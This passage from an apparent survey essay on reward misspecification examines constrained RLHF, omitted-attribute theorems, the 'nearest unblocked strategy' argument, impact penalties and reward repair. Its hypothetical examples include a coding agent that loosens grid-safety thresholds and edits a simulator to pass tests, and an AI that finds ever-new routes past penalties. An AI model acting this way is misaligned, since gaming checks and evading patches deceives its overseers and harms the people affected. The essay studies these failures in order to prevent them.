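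In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) return to penalizing violations with a fixed weight. They object that Lagrangian guarantees typically hold for an average over training iterations, whereas a developer deploys a single model. They prove a bound like the one given earlier, in which the largest possible excess over the limit is inversely proportional to the weight, but they choose a moderate weight without calculating that bound. Human evaluators preferred their model's responses in about 60% of comparisons, but Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost model, so the comparison cannot show how much the penalty contributed.

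Two papers partly answer their objection about averages. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes the updates so that convergence can be proved for the final model. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for control tasks by subtracting a small multiple of the squared multipliers from the Lagrangian. This is equivalent to putting a squared penalty on violations, so the solution falls slightly short of meeting a binding limit, as in the ranking example.

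### Objections and replies

Ramirez and colleagues accept that some quantities are preferences. If more diversity in a feed is always somewhat better and no particular level matters, a weighted sum describes the goal better than a hard threshold, which would create a distinction the designer does not believe in. They say that designers should decide whether a quantity is a requirement or a preference before choosing an algorithm. This is not always easy. In the ranking example, the floor of 7 is just the system's starting level, and someone could reasonably ask why 6.9 is unacceptable.

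Critics also point out that constrained training is difficult. Engineers usually estimate violations from small samples of data, the problems are nonconvex, and damping adds settings to tune. Ramirez and colleagues reply that the weighted sum is just as noisy and nonconvex, and only moves the difficulty into the choice of weights. They also recommend building the requirement into the system where its structure allows, for example with an output layer that can only produce permitted outputs. The limit then holds throughout training, which the Lagrangian method does not ensure.

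Some of the difficulties are specific to particular training methods. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a popular algorithm that takes each response's score, subtracts the average for responses to the same prompt, and divides by their standard deviation. If engineers combine the reward and the costs before this step, changing one multiplier also changes the divisor, and therefore the influence of every other term. In a driving experiment, the model missed the target for one requirement even though its multiplier was nearly as large as possible. Standardizing each term before combining them made the multipliers work better.

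The most serious objection is that a model can meet a limit in training and break it in use. Girgis and colleagues trained their driving model to satisfy three requirements at least 99% of the time. The table shows how often it did so in test scenes, with each term standardized separately.

| Method and scenes | No at-fault collision | Stays in drivable area | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
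| Equal fixed weights, ordinary scenes | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% |
| Fixed weights tuned by hand, ordinary scenes | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% |
| Learned multipliers, ordinary scenes | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% |
| Learned multipliers, harder scenes | 85.3% | 83.0% | 89.7% |

The learned multipliers did better than the fixed weights on all three requirements but fell short of 99% everywhere, and by a wide margin in the harder scenes. Ramirez and colleagues answer that requirements enforced through fixed penalties need not carry over any better, which is consistent with these results. This is a fair defence of constraints over fixed weights, but it offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to deploy the model.

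In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) set some prompts aside and train the model to keep its average cost, plus a margin for sampling error, below a threshold. They then use the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound exceeds the threshold, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the original model. The developer chooses the acceptable probability of passing an unsafe model by mistake.

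This guarantee covers new prompts of the same kind, and it treats the cost model's score as the measure of harm. Pandit and colleagues found cases where the score measures harm poorly. When a user asked how a character in a novel might pick a lock, the original Safe RLHF cost model gave a harmless response advising them to call a locksmith a score of 0.80, in the unsafe range.

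## The view that an incomplete patch leaves the harm open elsewhere

The argument that a patch leaves other ways to cause the harm has two versions. One is about attributes the objective omits, and the other is about strategies a rule fails to cover. Both began as informal claims, and researchers have since proved similar mathematical results.

### When omitted variables go to extremes

The best-known short statement about attributes comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he writes that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

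The word "often" matters because an objective that ignores a variable gives the agent no direct reason to move it. If each attribute in the ranking example had its own limit of 10, an agent maximizing revenue would raise A to 10 and could leave B, C and D anywhere. In the example itself, the shared limit on attention pushes them down, since every unit of D uses attention that could have produced revenue. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes the sentence alongside his claim that any sufficiently capable system will try to acquire physical and computational resources to succeed at its task. If that is right, variables that look unrelated to the task may still compete with it for energy or materials.

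Extremes also depend on the objective continuing to reward more of something. Suppose the designer sets a revenue target of exactly 5 with the objective −(A − 5)². An agent that makes room by shrinking the other attributes in proportion, as before, stops at about (5, 4.35, 4.35, 6.09), which is nearly as good as the best state. None of these values is extreme, so a modest target seems to avoid the problem.

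It may not if revenue fluctuates. The agent's expected score is then

E[−(A − 5)²] = −Var(A) − (E[A] − 5)².

Once average revenue is 5, the second term is zero and the agent can improve only by reducing the variance. Suppose the variance starts at 4, and the agent can cut it to 4/(1 + r) by diverting r units of attention to reserve advertising space for slow days. Planning for revenue of 5 uses 25 of the agent's 100 units. The agent puts the other 75 into reserves, because each extra unit reduces the variance a little more. This lowers the variance to about 0.05, but engagement quality, diversity and well-being all fall to zero. A modest target therefore prevents extremes when the agent can meet it reliably without them, or when the objective does not reward extra reliability.

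The online essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* raises a different objection, that extreme values are likely only if the agent knows its environment perfectly. It argues that an uncertain agent would avoid irreversible steps and learn more first, because something it destroyed might later prove useful. One commenter replied that Russell's claim follows from optimization theory, and that the essay had not considered whether gathering information would itself lead to extremes. The essay's author answered that textbook optimization lets the optimizer try any point, whereas an agent in the world cannot return from some states.

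This is a good reason to expect some caution, but caution protects an attribute only to the extent that the attribute might serve the agent's objective. If the ranking agent expects each unit of well-being to bring in 0.2 units of later revenue, it effectively maximizes A + 0.2D. It then keeps D at about 2, better than zero but far below 7. According to the essay, caution can be expected to delay the extreme outcome but not to prevent it.

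### The nearest unblocked strategy

The version about strategies comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* sets it out as a cycle:

1. The agent's objective has an optimum X that people recognize as harmful.
2. The designers add a penalty meant to cover everything harmful about X.
3. The agent's new optimum looks acceptable.
4. The agent becomes more capable and has more options. Its optimum is now X′, which resembles X but differs just enough to avoid the penalty.
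5. The designers write another penalty, and the cycle repeats.

The article's example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It begins by telling jokes and helping landladies with their rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine, and after they penalize every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to have a separate machine administer heroin, to pay humans to do it, and to run an advertising campaign persuading people to take it voluntarily. After the programmers penalize persuasion, the AI goes back to helping landladies. It does so only because it has run out of options at its current level of ability, though the programmers might think their list is complete. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains directly, it is too capable for them to edit its objective.

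The argument depends on three conditions. The agent must search for anything that achieves its goal, so that blocking one route leaves it looking for others. The domain must be too complicated for the designers to describe every similar route. The designers must also be unable to specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a designer who bans the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess fails the third, because the rules define a win exactly, so a chess program needs no list of forbidden ways to play badly.

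Rules that seem simple in words may be hard to specify in such domains. The Arbital article illustrates this with the word "poisonous". The set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary, and a few labelled examples are unlikely to define it.

The manipulative format discussed earlier gave the ranking system revenue of 16 with well-being at 2. Suppose the designer bans that format by describing it, and a slightly different format gives revenue of 15.9 with the same well-being. The ban lowers the agent's revenue by 0.1 and does nothing for users. A floor of D ≥ 7 excludes both formats and any other that would put D below 7, including ones nobody has thought of yet, because it restricts the harm rather than the method. The argument about strategies is strongest against lists of forbidden actions. A limit on an outcome is harder to get around if the outcome is measured well, but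 it leaves other attributes unprotected.

In the comments on the article, one reader largely agreed with the reasoning but doubted that it described a serious risk. The reader thought that maximizing something while excluding bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looked so unpromising that nobody sensible would design advanced AI that way. Yudkowsky expected that advanced agents would end up maximizing something over a rich set of options anyway. Developers already use simple objectives of this kind, such as X's ranking formula with its negative weights on blocks and reports, though that formula is very different from the agents Yudkowsky and the reader had in mind.

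### Why omitted attributes end at their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turn Russell's claim into a theorem, which requires stating their model more exactly. A state s is feasible if F(s) ≤ 0, where F is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. True utility and the proxy objective are both continuous, and each increases with every attribute it depends on. The agent changes the state gradually, and its proxy score converges to the highest feasible score, which they call complete optimization.

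Their Theorem 1 is that if the state converges to some final point, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that well-being is omitted from the proxy and ends above its minimum. Because F is strictly increasing, lowering well-being slightly creates some slack in the limit. Because F is continuous, the agent can then raise an included attribute, such as revenue, by a small amount and stay within the limit. This new state has a higher proxy score than the final state, since the proxy rises with revenue and ignores well-being. But under complete optimization, the final state already has the highest feasible score, so well-being cannot have ended above its minimum.

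The theorem explains the earlier results for an agent that maximizes A, with and without the patch. In the theorem's terms, a hard constraint of D ≥ 7 just raises the minimum for D from 0 to 7.

The limit in the ranking example, A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100, satisfies the assumption about F only for non-negative values. Below zero, lowering D makes D² larger, which uses up attention instead of freeing it. If D had a minimum of −5, the agent would still stop at D = 0, and the theorem's conclusion would be false. The minimums of zero keep the example where the assumption holds. They also limit the damage, since no state can be worth less than zero.

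Theorem 1 does not establish that the final state is bad. Suppose the four attributes instead shared a simple budget, A + B + C + D ≤ 18. An agent that maximized A would move from (1, 5, 5, 7) to (18, 0, 0, 0). Every omitted attribute would be at its minimum, yet true utility would still be 18. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that such a result may not be suboptimal. Whether it is harmful depends on how the trade-offs change as the agent moves further from where it started.

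### When the loss has no limit

Their Theorem 2 identifies when the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level of true utility u, it requires the set of states that satisfy F(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u, ignoring the attributes' minimums for now, to be *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. The simple budget does not meet this condition, because the agent could raise A and lower D by equal amounts forever without changing true utility.

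When the condition holds, complete optimization of any proxy of the kind described brings true utility down to u or lower, for any choice of u, if any one attribute the proxy omits has a low enough minimum. How low that minimum must be depends on u, the proxy and the attribute.

The omitted attribute's minimum has to be low enough for the agent to leave the set of states worth u or more. Because that set is compact, the attribute has a lowest value within it, and the agent can always leave if it can push the attribute below that value. From the state in the set with the highest proxy score, the agent can lower the omitted attribute slightly and raise an included one, as in the proof of Theorem 1. The resulting proxy score is higher than that of any state worth u or more. Complete optimization eventually takes the agent past the set's highest score, and from then on it can only be in states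 worth less than u, whatever route it takes or algorithm it uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse. If the set is not compact for some u, the agent can fully optimize some incomplete proxy while true utility keeps returning to u or above.

For the ranking example to illustrate unlimited loss, the total it limits has to keep increasing with an attribute even when that attribute is negative. Suppose a negative attribute adds its own value to the total instead of its square. Lowering D from 0 to −10 then frees 10 units of attention. Negative well-being could mean that the community is worse off than it would be without the platform. B and C still cannot fall below zero. The table shows the final true utility for two proxies, one containing only revenue and the other omitting only well-being.

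| Lowest possible D | Agent maximizes A | Agent maximizes A + B + C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 17.3 |
| −10 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| −100 | −85.9 | −75.5 |
| −1,000 | −966.8 | −942.6 |

The loss is finite for any given minimum, but it grows without bound as the minimum falls. Adding engagement quality and diversity to the objective helps a lot when well-being cannot go below zero, but makes little difference when well-being can fall far below that, because omitting well-being then accounts for almost all the harm.

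The set is usually compact because trade-offs get worse as the agent pursues them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true utility it adds per unit of the limit it uses up. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the set is compact if every attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases and eventually approaches zero. In the original ranking example, an attribute at level x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue, 0.1 for engagement quality and diversity, and 0.07 for well-being, so moving attention to revenue raises true utility. By the time revenue reaches 10, its sensitivity is only 0.05, while the sensitivities of the depleted attributes have become very large, so true utility falls.

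### How much a safe objective has to specify

Both theorems concern attributes that are missing from the objective. An objective can also be wrong about particular states, and Cross and colleagues ask how many such errors a designer can tolerate. In their simplest model, people and the agent each give every one of a finite number of states a score from 0 to 1, and the designer can check that the two scores disagree on no more than a certain fraction of states. If people give no state a score of 1, a catastrophic objective can pass this check even when only one error is permitted.

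One example is a railway junction with two switches and therefore four settings. People rate the best setting 0.9 and the one that causes a crash 0. An agent that agrees with them about the other three settings but rates the crash 1 will cause the crash. With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, and one error would still be enough. The agent would have to make more errors if people rated some settings as perfect, because it would also have to underrate every one of those. This worst-case result shows that a catastrophic objective could pass the check, but not that training is likely to produce one.

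Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, work with averages instead, and calculate how much information a safe objective must contain. They accept that designers can typically patch a particular failure once they identify it. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests. The utility company could penalize both tricks, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

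Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two robots. One is controlled by an untrained neural network, so it falls over and does little harm. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a randomly chosen objective, so it does everything it can to rearrange the world to suit that objective. Performance is catastrophic if its expected true value is below a threshold somewhere between the expected values for these two robots. Their theorem covers objectives that score only outcomes and that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. It does not cover objectives that score the agent's actions directly, as in training to imitate people.

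The derivation starts with a simple case, an infinite list of possible outcomes. Each is safe with probability p and attainable with probability q, all independently. The agent knows which outcomes are attainable and brings about the attainable outcome that its proxy ranks highest. If the proxy contains no information about safety, that outcome is safe with probability p. The designer wants it to be safe with a higher probability, V.

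1. Suppose q = 1/L for some whole number L. The attainable outcomes can then be generated by sorting all outcomes randomly into L groups and choosing one group at random to be attainable.
2. The designer doesn't know which group this will be, so what counts is the proxy's top-ranked outcome in every group. If the top outcome in group i is safe with probability V_i, the agent's overall chance of a safe outcome is the average of all the V_i.
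3. Without information, each V_i equals p. Raising one of them to V_i takes at least d(V_i, p) bits, where

   d(V, p) = V log₂(V/p) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Knowing what is safe in one group doesn't help determine what is safe in the others, so the total requirement is the sum of the requirements for each group. Because d is convex, this sum is smallest when every V_i equals V, which gives L × d(V, p), or d(V, p)/q.

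The general theorem has the same form, but it replaces p with a baseline slightly above the average result of maximizing an uninformed objective, and q with the highest *attainability* of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that an agent with full knowledge of its environment could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. The theorem divides by attainability because any one safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the designer has to supply roughly 1/q alternatives.

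The bound can be small. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, d is about 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, a safe objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo.

| Attainability | Least information required |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| One in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |
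| One in a billion billion | 291 petabytes |

A lower bound does not show that this much information would be enough. But with this threshold and baseline, the claim that a safe objective requires an impractical amount of information depends on attainability being far below one in a million. A patch written in 1,000 bits can supply at most 1,000 bits of information about what the designer values. By the same figures, an objective built entirely from such patches would need at least 2,300 of them at an attainability of one in a million, and at least 2.3 billion at one in a trillion.

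Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is too large to be practical. For the coding agent, an outcome is the complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

This seems to confuse the information needed to describe an outcome in full with the information needed to pick out a safe one. A full description may take terabytes, but the bound uses roughly the second quantity, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in 100 is safe, picking one out takes about 6.6 bits, however long its description. It would take a terabyte only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. They could be that rare, since nearly all conceivable sequences of logs are meaningless noise. However, a designer could rule out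 most of the noise with one general statement, which the theorem does not allow for because it treats the value of each outcome as independent.

### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem on information depends most on the assumption of independence. People's preferences have patterns, and a short requirement such as "no blackouts" excludes an enormous number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem to address it. They divide the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. An agent can therefore generalize perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The bound is the same, except that it uses the attainability of a cell, which is the best chance of reaching any of the outcomes in it.

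They argue that this kind of generalization may not help much, because similar outcomes should be attainable in similar circumstances. In the extreme case, either all the outcomes in a cell are attainable or none are. If the environment is also deterministic, a cell is no more attainable than a single outcome, and the bound does not fall.

The result depends heavily on this step. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the bound is still 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given cell about 63% of the time, and the bound falls below 4 bits. Real cases presumably fall in between.

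In the grid example, the company does not care about the exact sequence of log entries, as long as the electricity stays on and the safety systems still work. A capable agent could probably achieve that in most environments. This suggests that broad categories of good outcomes are much more attainable than single outcomes, which favours short objectives. But the company would still have to define "the safety systems still work" precisely enough that the agent could not satisfy the definition while defeating its purpose, and Yudkowsky argues that such definitions are rarely simple. The central question is therefore whether designers can describe a broad class of good outcomes without including bad ones, which the theorem does not resolve.

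Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems depend on a different assumption, that every attribute competes with the others for resources. Often an omitted attribute also helps the proxy. Suppose unhappy users leave, so revenue (A) can never exceed twice well-being (D). An agent that maximizes revenue then chooses A = 8.94 and D = 4.47, even though its objective omits D. Lowering well-being no longer frees resources for revenue, so the central step in the proof of Theorem 1 fails. The agent still provides only as much well-being as revenue requires, which is less than the 5 in the best state and the 7 at the start.

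*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about proxies in general. The effects of optimizing a proxy depend on the measure, the available choices and the environment, so some proxies do not become harmful, and stronger optimization does not always make things worse. But a proxy that correlates with the goal in ordinary conditions may fail once an agent maximizes it. In this example, well-being and revenue might look closely linked on a platform that was losing users, but the link would disappear once users had enough well-being to stay.

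Finally, all these theorems assume that the agent optimizes completely or almost completely. In the original ranking example, with the other attributes shrinking in proportion, an agent that stops at 99% of the maximum revenue leaves true utility at 12.3 instead of 10, and one that stops at 95% leaves it at 14.8, because the last few units of revenue require by far the largest reductions in the other attributes. This is encouraging for proposals to restrain the optimizer, which both Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and Marklund and colleagues discuss, but stopping slightly short is not always enough. In the modified example where well-being can fall to −1,000, an agent that stops at 99% of the maximum revenue and lowers well-being only as far as necessary still brings true utility down to about −945.

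## The view that the optimizer should be restrained or its objective kept under revision

The theorems on omitted attributes concern an agent that optimizes one fixed objective as far as it can. Some researchers accept that the objective will be incomplete and change those conditions, either by restricting what the agent may disturb or how strongly it optimizes, or by replacing the objective before the agent does much damage.

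### Freezing what the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider an agent that cannot change any attribute its proxy omits. The proxy is true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their current values. Because those attributes don't change, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility (Proposition 2).

The benefit of a freeze depends on which attributes the proxy includes. Suppose the ranking agent's proxy is A + B. Without a freeze, the agent ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), worth 14.1. If a freeze holds C at 5 and D at 7, they use 74 of the 100 units of attention, and the agent divides the other 26 equally between A and B.

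| Attributes in the proxy | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 5, 5, 7) | 18.0 |
| B and C | (1, 5, 5, 7) | 18.0 |
| B and D | (1, 6.08, 5, 6.08) | 18.2 |
| A and B | (3.61, 3.61, 5, 7) | 19.2 |
| A and D | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20.0 |

An agent that can change only A achieves nothing, because the frozen attributes already use all the remaining attention. The proxy's attributes also need the correct weights. With a proxy of 10A + B, the agent moves to (5.07, 0.51, 5, 7), which is worth 17.6, less than the starting state.

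The main difficulty is practical, because designers have to tell the agent which attributes to freeze and cannot list those they have not thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that avoiding effects on a large and unknown set of attributes is a hard problem.

### Revising the objective at intervals

Their other remedy is for a person to check the state at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the agent off. These checks alone cannot guarantee a gain. However short the interval, an agent could do net harm within it by destroying diversity very quickly for a tiny increase in revenue, and its proxy score would still rise. By Proposition 3, the best guaranteed result is zero gain, which the designer gets by switching the agent off immediately.

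To get a better guarantee, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it changes attributes no more than its proxy score requires. An efficient agent can still sacrifice diversity, but it puts all the resources this frees into the attributes in the proxy.

By their Theorem 3, the proxy should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity (true utility per unit of the limit used). If these are strictly more sensitive than all the omitted ones, any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility, provided the agent stays close enough to where it started. True utility rises because the agent moves resources from attributes where they add less to attributes where they add more. The agent has to stay close because sensitivities change as it moves.

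At the start of the ranking example, A is by far the most sensitive attribute, so a designer who can include only one should choose A. Even on the worst efficient route, which takes all the attention from B alone or C alone, true utility stays above 18 until A reaches 5, by which time the depleted attribute has fallen to 1. The designer has 40 days to step in if revenue rises by at most 0.1 a day, but only 40 minutes if it rises by 0.1 a minute. Proposition 4 generalizes this requirement as a limit on how far the agent can move between checks.

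Repeated revision can also stop before reaching the best state. If the agent takes attention only from C, then A and C both reach 3.61, with a true utility of 19.2. They are then equally sensitive, so no single attribute meets the theorem's condition.

Combining revision with freezing solves this. Under Proposition 5, the proxy in each round includes only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent freezes the rest. At (1, 5, 5, 7), the proxy includes A and D. The frozen attributes, B and C, use 50 units of attention, and the best division of the other 50 puts A and D at 5 each, so the agent reaches the best state, (5, 5, 5, 5), in one round. From (2, 4, 4, 8), where true utility is also 18, it takes three rounds. The agent lowers D to raise A, then lowers A to raise B, then lowers D to raise C, and true utility rises to 19.66, then 19.83, then 20.

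The rule works because a small trade from a less sensitive attribute to a more sensitive one always raises true utility, so the process can settle only where all sensitivities are equal. If true utility is concave and the limit is convex, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume here, no feasible state is better than that one.

However, to follow this rule, the designer must know how sensitive every attribute is, including the omitted ones. Someone who had never thought about community well-being could not identify it as the attribute to trade. Proposition 5 therefore helps designers who know what matters but can put only a few attributes in the objective at a time.

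### Penalizing impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to protect unnoticed attributes without naming them. Their agent maximizes u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R measures how much it changes the world, and μ is a weight. They cap u so that task success cannot offset an unlimited impact. The baseline for R is a world where the AI was never turned on. To make that a real possibility, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

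They propose comparing the two worlds on millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Most of these don't matter much in themselves. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

The exact formula for R makes a large difference. One proposal sorts possible worlds into cells according to the values of these quantities, compares each cell's probability with and without the AI, and takes the largest difference. Suppose the probability is spread evenly over a million cells without the AI, and over a completely different million with it. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is almost zero even though the AI has completely changed which cells are possible. Adding up the differences would avoid this problem.

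A simple impact penalty works well in the ranking example. Suppose the agent maximizes A minus μ times the total change in B, C and D from their starting levels.

| μ | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | (1, 5, 5, 7) | 18.0 |
| 2 | (3.16, 5, 5, 6.32) | 19.5 |
| 1 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | (7.56, 3.78, 3.78, 3.78) | 18.9 |
| 0.25 | (9.18, 2.29, 2.29, 2.29) | 16.1 |

Any penalty weight between about 0.4 and 7 improves on the starting state. The range is this wide because the penalty covers, in the right units, every omitted attribute that people value, and because the agent can move in small steps.

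Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a powerful AI may have no safe range of μ, the weight on the impact penalty. A designer might start with a very high μ and reduce it a million times while the AI does nothing, and then the next reduction could make it dangerous. Even the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the development of AI, so any useful action might count as high impact.

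They therefore look for ways to exempt the effects people want. In one scheme, two AIs help aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, and each calculates one coordinate. Each AI must keep its impact low on the assumption that the other is off, in which case the laser would miss whatever coordinate it gave. Both can therefore give the correct coordinate, and the laser hits. The scheme fails if the AIs can observe that they are both on.

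The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. If an AI cures a patient who would otherwise have died, the world differs from the baseline for as long as the patient lives, so the penalty gives the AI a reason to undo the effects of the cure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite later work from 2018 by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step and penalizes the agent for making other states harder to reach. This removes the incentive to undo earlier benefits, but it also gives the agent no reason to repair harm it has already done.

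Armstrong and Levinstein also note that several AIs could have a large impact together even if each had a small one. They suggest a fix but call it a patch, and they warn that people who keep patching an idea stop once they run out of objections, which may be before the idea is safe. An impact penalty is meant to make long lists of patches unnecessary, but its own definition seems to need patching.

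### Limiting optimization pressure

A designer can also limit how far the agent's behaviour moves from a baseline, without measuring the agent's effects on the world. Marklund and colleagues' baseline is a random choice among the policies that would be best for an agent with no information about its environment or about what people value. The agent maximizes λ times its expected proxy score, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its behaviour and the baseline, where λ is the optimization pressure. The solution reweights the baseline policies as in Cross and colleagues' example of optimizing power, with λ as the power and the proxy as the score.

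They prove in Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, that some proxy and some positive λ do better than the baseline, however little information the proxy is allowed to contain. The only condition is that the baseline policies are not all equally good. The proof uses a proxy made of random noise plus a faint copy of true value. As λ rises from zero, expected true value initially increases at a rate proportional to how much true value varies among the baseline policies, so a small amount of optimization pressure helps on average.

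Too much optimization pressure can reverse the gain. Suppose the baseline chooses a good policy 49.995% of the time, a useless one 49.995% of the time, and one that exploits the proxy 0.01% of the time. Their true values are 1, 0 and −1, and their proxy scores are 1, 0 and 3.

| Pressure λ | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −0.63 |

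The expected proxy score rises in every row, so a designer can't use it to tell when to stop. The theorem also doesn't identify the right pressure or guarantee that the designer's actual proxy will work at any pressure, and the improvement it does guarantee may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues point out that AI developers already limit pressure by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version and by stopping training early. They accept that either method also limits how much value the system can produce.

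Penalties for moving away from a baseline work best when the baseline is already good. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) explain that when the baseline is mediocre, a strong penalty keeps the agent mediocre, while a weak one leaves it free to exploit the proxy.

The penalty can also fail if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the baseline has a 1/s² probability of doing something that scores at least s purely because of an error in the proxy, and the agent raises that probability to p but otherwise behaves like the baseline.

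| Size of error s | New probability p | Contribution to average score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | At least 100 | 0.128 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | At least 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | At least 10,000 | 0.003 |

The agent gets a higher score for a smaller penalty by pursuing rarer and larger errors. It behaves like the baseline at least 99% of the time, so true utility hardly changes if it is bounded. The penalty may prevent a disaster, but the optimization achieves nothing useful. The agent cannot do this with thinner tails. If the probability of a score of at least s were e^(−s), an average score of 100 would require a divergence of about 94. Capping the proxy score also removes the problem, as it did for large penalties.

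### Learning what to correct

If restraint has too many drawbacks, designers can try to improve the objective. They usually do this by hand, watching what the agent does, editing the objective and training again. Each edit can create new loopholes. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament. It used warships as fuel tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with them. The organizers changed the rules to make swapping slower, but the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One involved a ship that sank itself when damaged to avoid slowing the fleet.

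Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate the editing process with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction to add to it. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the corrected proxy.
2. Record examples of its behaviour and of the behaviour of a reference policy, which need not be very good.
3. Ask people which example they prefer in each pair.
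4. Fit a new correction to all the preferences collected so far.

Many corrections could fit the same preferences, so the method adds two penalties to narrow the choice. One keeps the correction small wherever the original proxy ranked a pair correctly. The other applies where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, and favours lowering the score of the worse example over raising the score of the better one. This suits proxies that score bad behaviour too highly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard as the usual mistake.

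They tested the method on four simulated tasks. In one, the agent sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and its proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns. In another, it controls self-driving cars joining a motorway, and its proxy rewards average speed. The cars learn to block the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway can go faster. The other two tasks are giving insulin to a patient and watering tomatoes in a simple grid.

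After two rounds of correction, the repaired objective did better than every alternative method on three of the tasks and matched the best alternative on the traffic task. The alternatives included learning an objective from scratch and penalizing departures from the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues even used the true objective to choose the settings for the penalty method. The resulting policies from the repaired objective also outperformed the reference policy on every task.

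These results come from three runs per method, with preferences simulated from the true objective. Each round used 361 comparisons for the grid and traffic tasks, 1,521 for the insulin task and 6,241 for the pandemic task. At a minute per comparison, one pandemic round would take a person about 104 hours. A repaired objective is also still a proxy, and more optimization can expose its errors. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained agents for longer on the final objectives, performance held up or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell on the insulin task.

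The method can also stop too early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in which one correction leads the agent to an option better than the reference policy's. From then on, every comparison agrees with the proxy, so the method makes no further corrections and the agent never tries the best option. They prove that, under idealized assumptions including error-free preferences, the agent does at least as well as the reference policy once its behaviour stops changing, but this doesn't guarantee that it does as well as possible.

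Another proposal is for the agent to learn from the patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its designers forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. After a few such rules, the robot should be able to infer that it must not break any vases. Ideally, enough patches of different kinds would let it infer restrictions that nobody had written down.

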